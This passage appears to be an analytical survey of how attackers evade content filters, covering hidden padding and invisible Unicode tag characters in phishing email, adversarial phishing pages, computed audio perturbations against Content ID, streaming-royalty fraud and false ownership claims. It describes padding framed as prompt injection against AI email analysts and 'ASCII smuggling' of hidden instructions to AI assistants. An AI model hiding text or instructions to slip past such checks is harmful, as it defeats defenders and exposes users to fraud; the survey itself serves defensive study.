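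A reader who finds 100 stray words under an advertisement may become suspicious. Spammers can avoid this problem by hiding the padding. An HTML email, like a web page, has source code that determines what appears on screen, and the source can contain text that is never displayed. A filter that analyzes the source counts these words even though the recipient cannot see them.

*Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), by Barracuda, which sells email security, reports more than a million phishing emails with hidden text between April and mid-July 2026. The emails promised expiring reward points or gift cards, and the hidden text consisted of stories and project notes full of words such as "puppy", "training" and "book". In Barracuda's example, a dangerous 20-word link is placed inside a 400-word invisible story, so the suspicious part would be less than 5% of the text.

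Language models can now write this filler, as Lowd and Meek anticipated. They produce ordinary-sounding paragraphs at almost no cost, so every email can carry a different one. Retraining is harder than it was against a fixed word list, because the filter can't learn to treat the same few hundred words as signs of spam.

In *Prompt injection attacks don’t look like what you’re seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott describe two messages that their company, Sublime Security, caught in 2026. A fake cloud-storage renewal notice contained the text of a real Adidas newsletter, presumably because filters had let that newsletter through. Sublime's system flagged the notice because of other signals, including brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and a first-time sender. A message about health insurance contained an irrelevant scene in which colleagues discuss the wording of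 a guide, which Sublime's AI analyst recognized as an attempt at evasion.

Bertiger and Wescott classify this padding as a form of prompt injection, although it contains no instructions to the filter, and they see it more often than any other form. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, Wescott said the attackers were "seeing what they can get away with".

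Some phishers leave the harmless text visible but place it far below the lure. SC Media's *Phishing emails target AI defenses with unique obfuscation* describes 40 such emails, analyzed by the security company KnowBe4. Most had at least 100 line breaks between the lure and the harmless text, so few recipients would have scrolled down to it.

It is hard to say how common hidden padding is. Barracuda's million includes only detected messages, and there is no total to compare it with. In *Too salty to handle*, Cisco's security research group, Talos, searched about a month of email from the summer of 2025 for formatting that can hide content, and found it far more often in spam and other malicious mail than in legitimate mail. But the sample contained only messages that customers had reclassified, so it was not typical of mail in general. The search also counted invisible tracking images and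 alternative layouts for phones, which are found in legitimate mail too.

Hidden content has legitimate uses, so a filter can't block every email that contains it. Talos recommends removing the invisible text before any classifier analyzes the message. A filter can also classify a picture of the message as the recipient would see it.

Filters that skip this step can misjudge an email's language or purpose. In one phishing email that Talos examined, hidden French words confused Microsoft's language detection, although the visible message was in English. Talos also gave the source of another phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small language model. The model correctly described the email as a request for action, but a little hidden text changed its answer to scheduling a meeting. The demonstration used a single email, and Talos says the effect on full email security systems is "underexplored".

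### Microsoft's invisible characters

Besides padding a message with words that have negative weights, a spammer can lower its score by disguising words that have positive weights. Suppose that "funding" and "credit" contribute 1.5 points each to the message that scored 5. If the filter recognizes neither word, the score falls to 2 and the message passes. Older spam disguised words with visible misspellings, such as "vi@gra". A large phishing campaign in 2026 used invisible characters.

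Microsoft described the campaign in September 2026. Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes a block of "tag" characters that most programs do not display. Software still processes them, so security researchers had used them to hide instructions to AI assistants in ordinary-looking text. The trick became well known in 2025 as ASCII smuggling. To find out whether anyone was using it in email, Microsoft wrote a detection rule, or signature, that searched for the characters.

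The first version caught innocent messages that contained the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales, because these emojis are made with tag characters. After Microsoft excluded them, most of the remaining hits were also harmless and came from email-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers who were testing the trick.

The signature matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Microsoft's researchers examined a sample and found emails offering business loans and lines of credit, with no hidden instructions. The phishers had inserted a single invisible character into words such as "funding". The recipient saw a normal word, but a filter searching for that exact word found two fragments with an unfamiliar character between them.

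The same change can mislead a machine-learning classifier. Many language-processing models first divide text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A model may have learned in training that the token "funding" often appears in loan scams. If it instead receives "fun", a character that was rare in its training data, and "ding", what it learned about "funding" may no longer apply.

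Weekday volumes were between 1 and 2.37 million messages in the first weeks, with the peak on February 26. The messages almost stopped at weekends, which suggests scheduled bulk sending. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by about 80%. It dropped sharply again after May 15, about three months after the start, and only a small number of messages continued into June.

Fortra, another security company, had documented loan-themed phishing by the same operation before the invisible characters appeared, and Microsoft saw the campaign continue after the phishers had mostly stopped using them. Microsoft does not say why they dropped the characters.

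The senders also tried to look respectable. They used hundreds of disposable domains with names built from a small set of words, such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian". They sent the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform, so it came from servers with a good reputation. Most links in the mail pointed to the platform's tracking addresses. A filter that blocked those servers would also have blocked the platform's honest customers.

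ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the invisible characters on its own content-moderation systems. It said that messages with the characters received the same verdicts as messages without them, and that the systems treated heavy use of them as suspicious. If so, the mail passed ActiveCampaign's checks for some other reason.

It seems to have done little against Microsoft's filters either. Layers that did not depend on spotting the characters flagged more than 99% of the messages. These layers included the reputation of senders and links, classifiers for spam and phishing, and checks for impersonated brands. Microsoft can also undo the disguise by taking a picture of a message and extracting the visible words.

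This figure comes from a company describing its own product. The remaining share, up to 1%, could have been as many as 23,700 messages on the busiest day, though Microsoft may have caught some of those by their invisible characters. We also can't tell how well the trick worked against other providers, some of which may have relied more on matching words.

The invisible characters soon became useful evidence for defenders. Legitimate mail almost never contains tag characters outside three flag emojis, so a rule that looks for them produces few false positives. About 96% of the messages that Microsoft's signature matched came from the campaign's finance-themed domains, whereas nearly all matches had been harmless on the day before the campaign adopted the trick.

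In the example, splitting "funding" and "credit" lowered the score from 5 to 2. If the defender retrains the filter or adds a rule so that an invisible character inside a word adds 4 points, the disguised message scores 6, which is higher than the original. The defender can also delete the characters before the filter analyzes the text, but should record that they were there.

Tag characters are a worse disguise than harmless stories because honest senders rarely use them. They may work well on the first day, but defenders can easily recognize them after that. A filter that penalizes stories or newsletters will produce false positives, since honest senders write those too.

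The campaign is mixed evidence for the forecast that attackers would adopt methods aimed at learned models. The phishers took a trick made famous by research on AI assistants and used it on a very large scale. But spammers have long split suspicious words, and nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that the phishers computed their changes or tested them on a substitute model.

### Mail that passed every filter

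Most of these reports come from companies describing attacks they caught. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) instead examined malicious emails that commercial filters had missed at five companies, which together received more than 60 million emails a month. The filters removed 17% of this mail and delivered the rest. Employees reported about 14,000 delivered messages a month as suspicious, and over ten months the researchers collected 1,551 that experts had confirmed to be malicious.

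That is about three confirmed messages per million delivered. The true rate must be higher, because employees don't recognize or report everything.

Most of the 1,551 messages belonged to small, carefully prepared attacks, which gave automated systems little data to learn from. Many phishers registered their websites weeks in advance because filters distrust new domains. Some put the link in a QR code so that the victim would open it on a personal phone, outside the company's defenses. Many also used cloaking, showing a harmless page to security scanners and the phishing page to victims. Boulila and colleagues list padding messages with harmless text among the known techniques, but their main findings concern links and websites. Getting the text past a filter achieves little if a scanner follows the link and recognizes the phishing page.

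### One hundred evasive phishing pages

Some phishing detectors compare a screenshot of a website with the real pages of known brands. If a page looks like a bank's login form but is on a different domain, it is probably phishing. To evade these detectors, a phisher has to change the page's appearance enough to confuse the detector while still convincing a person that the page is the bank's.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of how phishers evade detection. (Gradients show which changes to an input would lower a model's score fastest.) They used logs from a security company's phishing detector, which combined several image classifiers for logos, page layout and login forms. In July 2022 the detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of inputs. Among pages associated with the 40 most-targeted domains, there were 9,174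 that it could not classify confidently and sent to human analysts.

Two of the researchers searched these screenshots for pages that someone might have altered to fool the detector. They stopped after finding 100 among about 4,600, or roughly 2% of the uncertain pages they checked. The rest had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo or a changing background.

| What the phisher had done | Pages (of 100) |
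|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped elements | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Added background patterns | 8 |
| Obscured the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked elements | 3 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because some pages combined several changes. A phisher could think of any of these changes without knowing anything about machine learning. Several make it harder for software to extract words from an image, as spammers were already trying to do with image spam in 2005.

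Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove how any page was made. An attacker could in principle have calculated how to blur a logo, but they think this is unlikely because blurring by hand takes less effort and works.

The study also covered only pages that the detector was uncertain about. If a phisher altered a page well enough to make the detector confident it was harmless, no analyst would receive it. The study is therefore good evidence about crude evasion, but much weaker on how often phishers use methods that avoid the analysts' queue altogether.

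Changes that take little effort also have a limited effect in experiments. In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024) built 18 phishing detectors and tested them against 12 kinds of attack. The attacks that an ordinary phisher could carry out reduced detection by 3–10%, and the most realistic ones had no effect on some detectors. In a separate test, changing both the web page and the numerical features computed from it could reduce the detection rate from 95% to zero. But to change those features directly, an attacker needs access to the inside of the detection system, and getting that access is much harder than evading the detector.

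### Ten pages against seven detectors

The number of queries an attack needs can be a misleading measure of the effort it takes, though researchers often use it. One example is a public contest in 2021, which Apruzzese and colleagues analyzed with data from the organizers.

Contestants received the source code of ten phishing pages and had to get each one past seven machine-learning detectors without changing how it looked in a browser. Each detector returned a probability that a submitted page was phishing, and anything below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Contestants could submit as often as they liked over 42 days, but ties went to the team with the fewest queries.

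Four teams achieved all 70 evasions.

| Place | Queries | What is known about the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two Kaspersky scientists, finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Finished on day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, finished by day 42 |

Submitting all ten pages once used 70 queries, so the winners needed fewer than five full rounds. By this measure they were about 30 times as efficient as the fourth team. But the third-place contestant worked alone and finished a month earlier, after 12 person-days. If the two winners had worked throughout the contest, they would have spent 84 person-days, seven times as many. They probably spent fewer, since they made their first submission on day 31.

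From day 12, the public leaderboard showed that 608 queries were enough, so later teams knew the number they had to beat. The winners said they had first considered building a copy of the detectors to practice on, which takes many queries but perhaps less human effort. They gave up the idea when they noticed how few queries the leader had used, and relied instead on their knowledge of how web pages are built. The scoring rule thus led them to choose a method that required a lot of skilled labor.

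A real attacker would care about the total cost:

cost = queries × cost per query + days of work × cost per day

Suppose a day of work costs $200 and the fourth team spent three days on its automation (both figures are invented). At one cent per query, the fourth team's attack costs about $700 and the third's about $2,400. At a dollar per query, the fourth team's costs $10,600 and the third's $3,000. The two attacks cost the same at about 19 cents per query. If the winners worked at least a quarter of their 84 possible days, they spent at least $4,200 on labor, so their attack is the most expensive of the three at one cent per query.

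A query to a commercial detector may cost much more than a cent. The contestants received an exact probability immediately and could try as many times as they liked. To learn how the detector in the 100-page study judged a page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, put the page online and wait to see whether it was added to a blocklist. Each attempt takes time and may use up a web address.

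### Whether altered pages still fool people

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to convince the victim. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 470 people in the United States. Each participant judged 15 screenshots, seven of them legitimate. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw pages altered to evade detection. The researchers made four types of altered page in the laboratory and checked that these evaded a detector they had built. The other altered pages came from the 100 real pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected.

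| Type of phishing page | Share recognized as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Real evasive pages | 63% |
| Laboratory: added typos | 85% |
| Laboratory: visible password | 56% |
| Laboratory: images added at the bottom | 53% |
| Laboratory: added background image | 50% |

Of the laboratory changes, only the typos made a statistically significant difference. Participants hardly noticed even a new background. Only three of the 89 explanations that the researchers analyzed for those pages mentioned it. Participants were also slightly worse at recognizing fake pages of brands whose websites they visited often, perhaps because familiarity made them overconfident.

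Ordinary phishing pages fooled 49% of participants, and real evasive pages fooled 37%. If the share of victims who hand over their passwords falls in the same proportion, evasion is worthwhile only when it raises the pass rate by at least a third. A page with typos fooled just 15%, so its pass rate would have to more than triple, while adding a background loses the phisher no victims.

The result for the real pages is harder to interpret than the laboratory results. Those pages may have looked suspicious because the phishers blurred the logos or because they were careless in other ways. The ordinary and evasive pages came from different sources and different years, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

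All the participants knew they were looking for phishing, which probably made them more alert than they would be at home. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by not mentioning phishing to its 126 participants. It showed them real phishing pages that a commercial detector had not automatically blocked. Some fooled most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognized others. The company behind the detector had supplied hundreds of such pages, most of them poorly made.

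The two groups disagree about whether to warn participants that they will see phishing pages. Draganovic and colleagues argue that a warning biases the answers, because phishing succeeds when people don't expect it. Yuan and colleagues reply that participants who don't know the purpose may give unreliable answers, and they point out that the earlier study had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether evasion made the pages less convincing. Both studies used screenshots, so neither measured how many people would have typed in a password.

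## Copyright matching of music and video

Copyright filters look for copies of songs and films whose owners have already supplied the originals. Listeners want to hear nearly everything in a pirated song, so a change large enough to confuse the filter may also annoy them. However, some of the largest known frauds against music platforms did not involve disguising a recording.

### From sound to fingerprint

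An audio fingerprint has to identify a copy even if it is compressed or starts two seconds later, so it records only a few features of the sound that survive such changes.

Companies rarely publish their methods. One exception is the method behind Shazam, a phone app that identifies a song playing nearby. University of Maryland's *Attacks on copyright systems* summarizes how it works:

1. *Spectrogram.* The program measures how much energy the recording contains at each frequency from moment to moment. The result is an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other, in which louder sounds are brighter.
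2. *Peaks.* It keeps only the points that are louder than everything around them. Noise and compression alter the quiet parts of a recording more than its peaks.
3. *Pairs.* Thousands of songs have a peak at 440 Hz, so one peak identifies very little. The program therefore joins nearby peaks into pairs, called hashes.
4. *Lookup.* It searches a database for known songs that contain the same hashes.
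5. *Threshold.* If enough hashes match, it reports a copy.

A hash consists of the two frequencies and the time between them:

hash = (f₁, f₂, t₂ − t₁)

Suppose a song has a peak at 440 Hz after 10.0 seconds and another at 660 Hz after 10.3 seconds. The hash is (440, 660, 0.3). If somebody uploads a video in which the song begins after 25 seconds of talking, the peaks occur at 35.0 and 35.3 seconds, but the hash is the same. In the database, this hash is listed at 10.0 seconds into the song, so the upload runs 25 seconds behind the original. In a real copy, hundreds of hashes give the same 25-second delay. An unrelated song may share some hashes by chance, but their delays will be scattered.

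The method tolerates a lot of damage. As a made-up example, suppose a clip has 600 hashes and the operator requires 30 matches. If noise destroys 30% of the peaks at random, a hash survives only when both of its peaks do, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. That leaves 294 matches, almost ten times the threshold. To get below 30, a pirate would have to destroy about 78% of the peaks.

The operator cannot simply set a very low threshold, because the program compares each upload with an enormous number of references. If there are M references and each has a probability e of matching an unrelated upload, then

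expected false matches per upload = M × e

With 100 million references, even a false match rate of one in 10 billion per comparison would produce a false match for about one upload in 100. A stricter threshold lowers this rate but makes evasion easier. If the operator in the example required 120 matches instead of 30, the pirate would need to destroy only 56% of the peaks.

Video systems also compare the pictures, and can use image hashing to do so. A method published by Saviaga and Toxtli instead uses object recognition software and builds the fingerprint from the order in which objects enter and leave the frame.

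### What YouTube does with a match

YouTube's matching system, Content ID, compares uploads with reference files from record labels, film studios and other rightsholders. A match can automatically produce a copyright claim. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, the rightsholder's settings determine whether YouTube blocks the video, runs advertisements on it for the rightsholder (who sometimes shares the revenue with the uploader), or only tracks how many people watch it. The settings can differ by country, so YouTube may run advertisements on a video in one country and block it in another.

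TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest official figures.

| Content ID in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 (up 14% from 2024) |
| Share of all copyright actions on YouTube | 99.48% |
| Rightsholders with access | 7,626 |
| Rightsholders who used it | 4,454 |
| Claims that rightsholders chose to monetize | over 90% |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
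| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |

Uploaders thus overturned about 8.7 million claims, or one in 290. This share may overstate or understate the fingerprint's error rate. YouTube counts a dispute as won if the claimant gives up the claim or fails to respond in time, so some valid claims lapse. A correct match can also lead to a wrong claim, for instance when the uploader has a license. But some uploaders with a good case never dispute the claim. In 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of claims made by hand, compared with 0.54% of automated claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

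Uploaders who appealed after a claimant rejected their dispute won 75% of the time. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached the stage where the claimant must sue or let the video stay up, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

By December 2024, YouTube had paid rightsholders more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through Content ID, up from more than $9 billion two years earlier. They therefore received roughly $3 billion in 2023 and 2024. YouTube processed over a billion claims in the second half of 2023 alone and 2.2 billion in 2024, so the average was less than a dollar per new claim, though a few popular videos probably earn far more than most.

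Rightsholders usually choose to monetize matched videos, so the videos normally stay online. An uploader who only wants people to see a video often has no reason to evade Content ID. Evasion mainly benefits uploaders who want to keep the advertising revenue or who have copied something the owner blocks, such as a new film.

Many other uploaders don't need the particular song they used. Someone who used a hit as background music for a holiday video, for example, can replace it. Since November 2026, YouTube has offered creators outside the European Economic Area a choice of four AI-generated instrumentals to replace a claimed song, according to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*.

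### An attack computed on a copy of the method

Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, tested whether computed perturbations could defeat music matching. They had three reasons to think such matching was vulnerable.

A copyright filter, like other content filters, receives an uploaded file exactly as the attacker saved it. Its operators must also be careful to avoid false matches, which may block somebody's own work, whereas an app that names songs can guess when it is uncertain because a wrong guess does little harm. The copyright filter has to distinguish a vast number of recordings, many of them very similar, such as two orchestras playing the same symphony.

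The argument about similar recordings is weaker than the other two. It relies on an analogy with image recognition, where researchers found it easy to make a model confuse one breed of dog with another. But a pirate needs the upload to match no protected work, because mistaking one protected song for another still produces a claim. Similar recordings help the pirate mostly because they force the operator to demand closer matches.

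Saadatpanah and colleagues had no access to a commercial system, so they built a substitute from Shazam's published method. That method uses hand-written rules, but the standard techniques for computing perturbations need a differentiable model, which makes it possible to calculate how a small change to the input will alter the output.

They therefore rebuilt the main steps as a small neural network. The first layer smooths the sound, the second computes the spectrogram, and the third finds peaks by comparing each point with the loudest point nearby. The fingerprint is a map of these peaks. It changes in sudden jumps, so they also defined a smooth measure of how closely two fingerprints agree. A program could then adjust a recording little by little to reduce the agreement, within a limit on how much the sound could change.

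In the white-box test, the researchers attacked this substitute directly. Changes they described as unnoticeable to people removed almost all of the hashes. But these changes could work by moving each peak a single step in the spectrogram, so a different system might still recognize the song. For the transfer attack, they made the program move the peaks farther, which required changing the sound more. They also tried a "remix" version that pushed the fingerprint toward that of another song, because the added sound then seemed more natural.

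The transfer attack was tested on 30-second fragments of Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok", against Content ID and AudioTag, a free music recognition service. Both systems recognized the original fragments but not the altered ones. The table shows the size of the changes on a scale where the full range of the audio signal is 1.

| Target | Type of change | Largest change at any point | Overall size of change (ℓ₂ norm) |
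|---|---|---|---|
| Own model, 90% of hashes removed | Computed | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Own model, 99% of hashes removed | Computed | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| AudioTag | Computed | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| AudioTag | Random noise | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Content ID | Computed | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Content ID | Random noise | 0.32 | 0.19 |

AudioTag was about as easy to evade as the researchers' own model by the first measure, but harder by the second. The overall change had to be more than three times as large as the one that removed 99% of the hashes, and for Content ID about twelve times as large.

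The computed changes to the Content ID fragments were "quite noticeable", although people could still recognize the songs immediately. The team described the noise in the AudioTag fragments as hard to notice in its 2019 preprint, but called the changes for both services audible in the abstract of the published paper. Knowing something about the matching method clearly helped, since random noise had to be three to four times as strong at its peak to have the same effect.

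The experiment showed that a transfer attack on Content ID was possible in 2019. Saadatpanah and colleagues name only two songs, though the University of Maryland page mentions "numerous" ones, and they do not report what share of attempts succeeded. A pirate with a thousand uploads would need to know that share and how long the uploads stayed online. The researchers did not ask listeners whether they would tolerate the noise.

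The result is also hard to apply to Content ID in 2026. YouTube may have changed the system since the researchers notified the affected companies. Saadatpanah and colleagues thought commercial systems probably relied on trained neural networks, unlike their own simple substitute. They had no expertise in audio processing and expected specialists to find stronger attacks that were harder to hear. They also noted that defenders could train their systems on perturbed recordings, as spam filters can learn from padded messages.

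### Crude changes and sturdier fingerprints

Pirates can alter a recording without having to calculate the changes. They can change its speed or pitch, add noise, or talk over it, and they can crop a video, mirror it or put a border around it. Some of these changes affect the whole fingerprint. Speeding up a song, for example, raises its frequencies and shortens the gaps between its peaks, which changes all three numbers in every hash.

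These tricks are easy, but defenders can anticipate them. AudioTag advertised that it could recognize songs despite noise, distortion and changes of speed. According to Saadatpanah and colleagues, Li and colleagues trained their 2019 image fingerprint on mirrored pictures and on pictures with added noise and borders. Saadatpanah and colleagues expected such training to help against the changes it covered, but not against a perturbation computed to defeat the trained model.

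Newer music research has continued in this direction. Araz, Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification*, trained fingerprinting models with more realistic simulations of room acoustics. Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, took large models already trained on a great deal of music and trained them further on stretched, pitch-shifted, compressed and filtered recordings. The resulting fingerprints were more reliable than those from models trained from scratch.

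Both groups were preparing for distortions that arise when people record, edit or compress music. A model that handles those distortions better is harder to evade by crude means, but this is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who computes a change specifically to fool it.

A computed perturbation damages a song less than equally effective noise does. Whether this is worth the pirate's trouble depends on the audience. Someone who can hear a song free on its official channel has little reason to listen to a noisy copy. Viewers of a film still in cinemas have fewer alternatives and may put up with a cropped picture, as boxing fans do, so the pirate has less need of a computed change.

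### Advertising on copied uploads

Copied films reach large audiences on YouTube. According to TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows*, Krzysztof Franaszek of Adalytics, a company that studies online advertising, found unauthorized uploads that together had more than 250 million views. Over 200,000 people had already watched one of them, a copy of Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* remake, which was released on May 23, 2025.

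Suppose an uploader earns $2 from advertising per thousand views (an invented rate). The copy of *Lilo & Stitch*, with 200,000 views, would then have earned $400, and all 250 million views would have earned $500,000, divided among everyone who uploaded the films. Disney's loss could be much larger than the uploader's gain. If one viewer in twenty would otherwise have bought a $10 ticket, the 200,000 views cost the industry $100,000.

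A pirate who earns $400 per successful upload would hesitate to spend weeks developing a perturbation for a single film, but a method that worked on hundreds of films could be worth the effort.

Franaszek suggested that Content ID might not be working as intended. YouTube's spokesman, Jack Malon, replied that it had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year. But 2.2 billion is the number of claims for 2024, and one video can attract several claims, as YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains. The number of matches also doesn't measure how many copies the system missed.

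A pirated film on YouTube is evidence of fingerprint evasion only if Content ID should have matched it and didn't. The owner may never have supplied a reference file, or may have chosen to leave the film up and collect the advertising revenue.

### Royalties from artificial streams

According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, made millions of dollars by obtaining hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and using automated accounts to play them billions of times. The songs were new and Smith had the rights to them, so copyright filters had no fingerprints to match them against.

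Spotify, Apple Music and similar services generally pay a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to how often each song is played. If the pool is P, legitimate songs receive S streams, and a fraudster adds s false ones, then

fraudster's income = P × s / (S + s)

If a $1 million royalty pool is divided among 250 million legitimate streams, each stream earns 0.4 cents. If a fraudster adds 10 million false streams, he receives about $38,500 and everyone else's rate falls to about 0.385 cents. No single musician is likely to notice such a small reduction. When the pool is fixed, the fraudster's share comes entirely out of other people's royalties, though Smith's lawyers argued that his scheme had no real effect on artists. The false accounts also pay subscription fees, which add a little to the pool.

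Smith supplied the audience as well as the songs, so in the profit formula the conversion rate was 100% for every stream that the platforms counted. In an October 2017 email, Smith calculated the income from 1,040 accounts that each played about 636 songs a day:

1,040 × 636 × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year

Each account would bring in about $95 a month, well above the price of an ordinary subscription. Smith's estimate of half a cent per stream was probably too high, because in February 2024 he boasted of 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which is 0.3 cents per stream. The accounts generated 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). At 0.3 cents per stream, that month was worth about $240,000.

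Smith needed the AI-generated songs to spread his streams thinly, because the platforms were looking for unusual listening patterns. At 661,440 streams a day, each song would get more than 6,600 daily plays if there were 100 songs, but fewer than seven if there were 100,000. In 2018 Smith wrote to two associates that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams".

Smith had first used a music publicist's catalog and then tried to sell false streams to other musicians, but neither provided enough songs. In 2019, an AI music company agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the songs' streaming revenue. At the minimum fee, each song cost between 20 cents and $2.

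The scheme was only loosely an attack on a content filter. Smith spread the streams thinly and hid who controlled the accounts to evade systems that detected abnormal behavior. The indictment contains no sign that he used perturbations or substitute models.

Smith also failed to avoid suspicion. A distribution company warned him about suspicious streams in March and October 2018, and a streaming platform raised the same concern in March 2019. He denied everything and continued. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that distributes songwriters' royalties in the United States, stopped paying him in the spring of 2023, five years after the first warning. In this case, detection mattered less than how companies responded to it.

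Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on October 6, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Smith also agreed to give up $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. The indictment had put the proceeds at more than $10 million.

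Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years in prison. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) calls this the first conviction for streaming fraud in the United States. An industry group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, had told the court that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" encouraged such fraud. In the profit formula, this means fraudsters treated the expected loss from punishment as close to zero.

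Songs have since become much easier to generate. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported in October that the French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks accounted for 1–3% of streams, but up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If both figures applied to the same period, fraudulent plays of AI-generated music would make up at most about 2.6% of all streams.

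Deezer concludes that people upload such tracks mainly to commit fraud. The figures support this less directly than they seem to, because they measure streams rather than uploads. A few heavily manipulated tracks could produce most of the fraudulent streams, while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that hardly anyone plays. The figures also leave out any manipulation that Deezer failed to detect. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits when they take the problem seriously.

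Deezer uses a classifier to recognize music from generators such as Suno and Udio, and excludes those tracks from its recommendations. By August 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million. It also withholds royalties for streams that it identifies as manipulated, whether the music was made by people or AI. This hurts fraudsters more than exclusion from recommendations, because automated accounts can play songs that Deezer never recommends. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete AI-generated tracks that were linked to fraud or had gone unplayed for months, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. Fraudsters would then have to keep replacing the large catalogs they use to hide their streams.

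### False ownership claims

A fraudster can also make money from the matching system by posing as the rightsholder. Jose Teran and Webster Batista did this through a company called MediaMuv. According to federal prosecutors in Arizona, they falsely claimed to control more than 50,000 songs, many of them by Latin American musicians, and collected more than $20 million in royalties from YouTube videos between 2017 and 2021. Both men pleaded guilty. In 2023 Teran was sentenced to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46.

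Content ID's fingerprinting helped the fraudsters. Once YouTube had a song on file under MediaMuv's name, the system found videos that used it and directed their advertising revenue to MediaMuv. More accurate fingerprinting would have found more videos and earned the two men more money, because the false information was in the ownership record, which fingerprinting cannot check. They earned only about $400 per song on average, but automatic searching let them claim tens of thousands of songs.

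The people best placed to object to MediaMuv's claims often had little reason to do so. A fan who uploads a favorite song knows that somebody else owns it, but can't easily tell whether MediaMuv is that owner. The musician loses the money, but may not know that the video exists. YouTube can notice a conflict if the musician has also registered the song, but a false claim creates no conflict if nobody else has registered it. YouTube acknowledged in its first copyright report, in 2021, that reference files with flawed or conflicting ownership data cause problems between rightsholders.

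A false claimant also benefits when the uploader delays. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, if an uploader waits more than five days to file an appeal, YouTube holds the revenue only from the date of the appeal. If the uploader never objects, the claimant gets all the revenue.

YouTube's main protection is to restrict who can use Content ID. Anyone can request a removal through its public web form, and in 2025 YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of those requests to be probable false claims of ownership. The rate of attempted abuse was more than ten times the rate in the other tools. These figures include only the abuse that YouTube recognized. Restricting access also does not stop a fraudster who works through an approved company. MediaMuv worked through one that managed Content ID claims for clients, and the scheme lasted about four years.

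## Detection of illegal and prohibited images

Platforms find known illegal images much as they find known songs, by comparing compact codes. Child-protection organizations, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), supply codes for previously identified abuse images, so platforms can recognize the images without holding copies of them.

The code is called a perceptual hash because it depends on what the image looks like. A cryptographic hash, the kind used to check that a file is intact, finds only exact copies. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, points out that a perceptual hash compares images, not the things they depict, so similar pictures of different objects may match, while two very different photographs of the same object will not.

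### How two images match

One simple method shrinks an image to an 8-by-8 grid of gray squares, then makes a 64-bit code by writing 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. Resizing or recompressing the image hardly affects which squares are brighter, so the code stays nearly the same.

The filter counts the positions at which two codes differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position, so the distance between them is 1. Two images match if

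distance between their codes ≤ T

where T is the largest distance the operator allows.

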